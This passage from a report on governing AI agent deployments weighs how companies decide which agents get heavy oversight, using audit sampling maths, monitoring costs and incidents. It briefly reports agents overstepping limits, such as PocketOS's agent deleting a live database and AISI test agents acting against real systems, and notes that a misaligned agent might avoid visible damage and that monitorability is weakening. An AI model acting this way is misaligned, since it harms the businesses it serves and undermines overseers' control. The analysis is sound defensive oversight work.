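The paths look easier to find in hindsight than they were. Everyone knew which credential to look at once the PocketOS database was gone, but an earlier search would also have turned up credentials in other files, and a small company would have had to check what each one could do. The incidents show that tracing could have found these paths, but they don't show how many harmless paths an analyst would have had to follow first.

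The four cases are also weak evidence about the largest harms. The Binance theft, by far the most expensive, fell well short of OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. There is also no public evidence that any of the agents was deliberately working against its owner. PocketOS's agent appears to have made a mistake, and outsiders carried out the thefts from Drift's customers and Binance. A misaligned agent might deliberately avoid the kind of sudden, visible damage that exposed these incidents.

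## How can the blind spots be reduced, and at what cost?

Scoping can fail because nobody named a harmful outcome, nobody knew about an agent or a credential, an analyst stopped tracing too early, or somebody changed a deployment after its last review. No single remedy deals with all four problems, and every remedy takes money or staff time away from heavy oversight.

To compare the costs, imagine a company that keeps 50 deployments under heavy oversight, at $20,000 a year each, and 2,000 under light oversight. An hour of skilled staff time costs $100.

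### Minimum safeguards for every deployment

Some safeguards take little enough effort to use on every agent. A sensible set would include a named owner, a separate account, a log the agent cannot edit, a way to stop the agent, a limit on payments, and a delay before any deletion becomes permanent. These help with every kind of missed case because they work even if nobody suspected the deployment was dangerous.

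The loss of PocketOS's database is good evidence for delaying deletions. If Railway's 48-hour delay had covered the command the agent used, PocketOS could have undone the deletion even though nobody had spotted the path to harm. A delay would not have helped Drift's customers, because the thieves copied records and deleted nothing.

At $500 a year per deployment, these safeguards would cost $1 million a year for the 2,000 lightly supervised agents, as much as the company spends on heavy oversight. Building the logs and delays once, on a platform that all the agents share, would cost less. Departments may still be reluctant to pay. In a mathematical model of cyberattacks, Nagaraj and Lee find that organisations spend too little on prevention when harm can spread between them, and that the shortfall grows the further it can spread. Departments that share systems have a similar incentive to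 underspend, so head office should probably set minimum safeguards and pay for them.

### Automated discovery of agents and credentials

Software can search a company's accounts, network traffic and supplier payments for agents missing from its register, and search its files for forgotten keys. It should also check what each credential allows, because the label may be wrong. PocketOS thought its credential could only manage web domains, but it allowed more than that.

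Running the search costs little compared with following up the results. If it finds 3,000 credentials and each takes ten minutes to check, the work takes 500 hours and costs $50,000. The search program also needs heavy oversight, because it can read every file and list every key, and anyone who controlled it could cause most of the outcomes the company fears.

A company can't search its suppliers' systems. A Drift customer could have found the chat tool's connection to its own records, but not how Salesloft stored the token for that connection. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents that one organisation governs, agents from several organisations that work under agreed rules, and agents on the open internet with no central authority. An organisation can inspect everything itself only in the first case. In the second, it could write contracts that require suppliers to report which credentials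 they hold. On the open internet, it can do little more than restrict its own agents.

### A bottom-up check of the top-down list

To catch outcomes missing from the list, a second pass can start from the register and ask the same questions about every deployment:

- What can it read, change, delete, pay for or send outside the company?
- Who can give it instructions, and which other agents act on its output?
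- What is the worst thing it could cause, whether or not that outcome is on the list?

A hospital manager who considered the last question for the scheduling agent might have thought of cancelled cancer scans.

Assessing an agent's risk through separate questions probably works better than giving it one overall rating. The Journal of Accountancy describes research in which auditors planned group audits better when they assessed risk in parts rather than as a whole. They paid more attention to qualitative risks, which auditors typically underweight. Managers rating agents could make the same mistake by noticing how many transactions an agent handles and overlooking what its password gives it access to.

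At 20 minutes per deployment, the pass would take about 680 hours and cost $68,000. Software could fill in most of the permissions, and people would answer the other questions.

### Rival lists of harm paths

A second team can find outcomes and steps that the first team did not think of. It should write its own list before seeing the first team's, because people shown an incomplete fault tree rarely realise how much is missing.

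Comparing the two lists gives a rough estimate of how many paths both teams missed. Suppose the first team lists 40 paths and the second lists 30, with 24 paths on both lists. The second team found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the paths that exist, the total is 30 ÷ 0.6, or 50. The teams found 46 between them, so about four are missing. The number missing is probably higher, because both teams will miss paths that are hard for anyone to see. Including people with different jobs, such as a nurse or a warehouse supervisor, should reduce the number of paths that both teams miss.

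The seven teams that analysed the European ammonia plant produced different scenarios but all found the most important hazards. This suggests that a second team is more likely to find new routes to a known disaster than a new kind of disaster.

The second team must also have no stake in the result. The PCAOB tells auditors not to use the work of people with little objectivity, however competent they are. Managers whose own agents might come under heavy oversight have little objectivity here.

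If the first analysis took four people six weeks, a second would cost another $96,000. The company could save money by asking the second team to examine only the list of outcomes and the shared components, where one omission can affect hundreds of deployments.

### Reassessment after a change

Boeing's analysis of its flight software became outdated when the company made the software more powerful. Looser permissions may also have made any earlier analysis at Binance outdated. A company can guard against this by deciding in advance which changes require tracing the paths to harm again.

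| Change | What to examine again |
|---|---|
| New permission or credential | Everything it opens, including further credentials |
| New tool or connection | What the agent can now affect, and who can now influence it |
| New model or instructions | Whether safeguards tested with the old version still work |
| New use | Which safety claims now depend on the agent |

Reviewers should compare the deployment with its state at the last full trace, rather than with the previous version. Otherwise, they could miss a path to serious harm that opens only when several small changes combine.

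If each of the 2,000 deployments changes six times a year and each change takes 15 minutes to review, the reviews will take 3,000 hours a year and cost $300,000. The company can reduce this cost by having software redraw the permission graph after each change and alert a person only if a new path to a named outcome appears. If that happened after 2% of changes, the company would need 240 full traces a year, which would cost $96,000 at four hours each.

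Software will miss some changes in how an agent is used. For example, a hospital team might start using its meeting-summary agent to write instructions for patients going home. Nobody has changed the agent's permissions, but a mistake could now injure someone. One solution is for every approval to expire after a year, so that the owner has to describe what the agent currently does.

### Removing a permission instead of supervising its use

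If an agent does not need a dangerous permission, the company should remove that permission rather than pay someone to monitor its use. This closes every path to harm that depends on the permission, including any that analysts missed.

In Nagaraj and Lee's model, removing a dangerous ability also continues to work however capable attackers become, while detection has to keep improving to match them. This holds as long as nobody restores the permission or finds another route to the same harm.

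Removing permissions that an agent hasn't used for several months is a good first step. Some will be needed at the end of the year or in an emergency, so staff need a quick way to request them back.

Removing a permission is more disruptive when the agent uses it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents internet access in cybersecurity tests to match the tools a real attacker would have. In a few runs, the agents used it to act against real systems. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its highest-risk tests, tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered the design of its tests. AISI reported the incident in August and was not ready to resume most testing until around the start of October. Tighter access may also make the tests less realistic.

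### Random checks of deployments under light oversight

The company can estimate how many dangerous deployments it has left under light oversight by checking a random sample. It traces each deployment in the sample as carefully as it would a suspicious one and counts those with a path to a serious outcome.

Suppose the company checks 60 of its 2,000 lightly supervised deployments and finds no problem. If a share *p* of the deployments were dangerous, the chance of 60 clean checks would be about (1 − *p*)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 4.9%. The company can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of these deployments, or roughly 100, are dangerous.

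Medical researchers use a shortcut called the rule of three. If *n* patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the 95% upper limit on its frequency is about 3/*n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples larger than 30, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug regulators require it.

If 300 checks are all clean, the rule gives a limit of 1%, or 20 deployments. The exact limit is slightly lower, at 18, because the company has checked a sizeable part of the group. At four hours per check, 60 checks cost $24,000 and 300 cost $120,000.

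The company may want more than 95% confidence if the possible harm is severe. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula that works for any confidence level. At 99% confidence, the limit is about 7.4% after 60 clean checks and 1.5% after 300.

Random checks are much better at revealing a common problem than a rare one.

| Dangerous deployments among the 2,000 | Chance that 60 checks include at least one | Chance that 300 checks include at least one |
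|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 15% |
| 10 | 26% | 80% |
| 20 | 46% | 96% |
| 100 | 96% | Almost 100% |

If only one deployment could destroy the company, the company would probably miss it by checking 300. It would need to check 1,900 to have a 95% chance of including it. Tracing backwards from the outcome takes far less work, provided somebody has named the outcome.

These figures also hold only if checkers recognise every dangerous path they encounter. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that a result of zero means little unless the reader knows how thorough the search was. If checkers notice only half of the dangerous paths, the limit after 60 clean checks doubles to about 10%, or 200 deployments. The company can measure the share they notice by planting harmless test keys in some deployments' files and counting how many the checkers find.

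### How auditors choose the number of sites

The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) sets rules for bodies that certify the management systems of organisations, including organisations with many sites. The first audit must cover at least the square root of the number of sites, and auditors must choose at least a quarter of the sample at random (IAF, 2023). For a bank with 1,700 local branches, auditors would have to visit at least 42, choosing at least 11 of them at random.

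For the company's 2,000 deployments, the rule requires 45 checks, at least 12 of them random. Only the random checks support a confidence limit. If 12 random checks found no dangerous deployments, the upper limit on the share that are dangerous would still be 22%, or about 440 deployments. The rule therefore requires too few random checks to show that dangerous deployments are rare.

The IAF also limits sampling to sites that do very similar work. Otherwise, auditors have to visit every site at first and 30% of them in each yearly follow-up. The company could likewise sample from 400 letter-drafting agents with identical permissions, but trace each unusual agent individually.

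When auditors find a fault at one site, the IAF requires the organisation to investigate whether other sites have it. The certifier must then check more sites, or check them more often, until it is satisfied. The organisation can't solve the problem by dropping the faulty site from the certificate. Similarly, a company that finds a forgotten key in one project folder should search every folder before assuming the key was an isolated mistake.

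Auditors of company accounts can use risk, rather than a fixed proportion, to decide how many business units to audit. *Managing group audit risk in a multicomponent audit setting* (2017), by Graham, Bedard and Dutta, describes a method that combines professional judgement with basic statistics to find the minimum number, allowing for both the units nobody audits and the errors auditors may miss in the others. A shorter article with the same title (2018) explains that auditors using the method write down their assumptions. For AI agents, these would include how similar the deployments are and how often a check would reveal a dangerous path.

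### Making checks hard to predict

AS 2201 requires auditors to vary their tests from year to year, partly to make them unpredictable. They might test a control in a different month, change the number of tests or use a different combination of methods. This also applies to tests at different business units. Auditors may also examine accounts they did not consider significant, so a company cannot assume that those accounts will go unexamined.

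Unpredictable checks matter when someone could exploit knowing what will be checked. HealthSouth's accountants allegedly did this by keeping false entries below the amount their auditors questioned. Similarly, a manager could design an agent to score just below the cut-off for heavy oversight.

*Can strategic reasoning prompts improve auditors' sensitivity to fraud risk?* tested auditors in a game in which managers could misstate several accounts. The auditors tended to concentrate on "high-risk" accounts, which left the others open to fraud. When the researcher prompted them to think about how managers would expect and respond to an audit, they did more work, and almost all of the extra work was on "low-risk" accounts. This happened whether they had many resources or few.

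Announcing that checks are unpredictable may also deter people. The University of Alabama describes a study in which managers were less likely to commit fraud when they knew auditors were anticipating their moves. A company could tell its staff that it checks agents at random, without revealing which agents or when. This would do nothing about honest mistakes, since an engineer who has forgotten a key has no reason to hide it. The number and quality of the checks matter more than surprise for such mistakes.

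### Should every deployment get the same safeguards instead?

The case for dropping scoping is strongest where people sort deployments badly. Dangerous deployments that are missed get the least protection, and managers can exploit any cutoff they know about. Applying the same safeguards to every deployment would avoid both problems and the work of sorting.

Heavy oversight of all 2,050 deployments would cost $41 million a year. If the company instead spread its current $1 million evenly, each deployment would get about $490. Suppose 40 of the deployments are equally dangerous, and scoping has put only 20 of them under heavy oversight. If heavy oversight prevents 80% of the losses from those 20, it prevents 40% of the losses from all 40. Uniform safeguards would be better only if $490 per deployment could prevent more than 40% of those losses.

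A delay before deletion and a separate backup cost little and could prevent most permanent losses from accidental deletions. A wrong prescription costs more to catch because someone with medical knowledge has to examine it. The objection therefore holds for safeguards that software can apply to everything, but not for those that depend on scarce human attention.

### Would automated monitoring make scoping unnecessary?

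Software can watch every agent at once without tiring. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that effective monitoring can detect mistakes and unauthorised actions, then trigger automatic safeguards or human review. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check blocked many more dangerous commands than human reviewers did. If such a check costs almost nothing per action, a company may see little reason to watch only some of its agents.

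The company would still have to choose which alerts to investigate. If each of the 2,050 agents takes 100 actions a day and the monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of them, staff will receive about 1,000 false alarms a day. At two minutes each, these would occupy more than four people full time. Tracing harm paths helps the company decide which alerts need an immediate response. Tracing also provides information the monitor needs, such as which database is live and which is a copy.

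Monitoring may also become less reliable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected. A company that had stopped tracing paths to harm would not know which deployments to restrict if its monitor became unreliable.

Some harm happens too quickly for monitoring to help, unless the monitor can block an action before it takes effect. A company should use such monitors widely, but it should not exempt a dangerous deployment from heavy oversight just because it has a monitor.

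### What if heavy oversight fails?

Scoping achieves little if the oversight it leads to is only a formality. Most of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command, so a company could identify every dangerous agent correctly and still fail to stop them. Managers might even make things worse by giving those agents more to do because they are labeled "heavy oversight".

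Even good oversight leaves a substantial total risk across many deployments. Journal of Accountancy's *Component Materiality for Group Audits* (2008) describes five business units, each with a 5% risk that auditors miss a material error. The chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If each of the company's 50 heavily supervised deployments had an independent 5% chance a year of a serious failure that its overseers missed, the chance of at least one would be 92%. To lower that to 5%, the company would have to cut each deployment's annual risk to about 1 in 1,000.

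This is a good reason to test heavy oversight, for example by planting faulty requests, but not to abandon scoping, because spreading the same reviewers over 2,050 agents would leave them even less time for each decision. Removing permissions would help more. If the company could take 40 of the 50 deployments off their paths to serious harm this way, the chance of at least one serious failure among the remaining ten would be about 40%, and the reviewers would have five times as much time for each agent.
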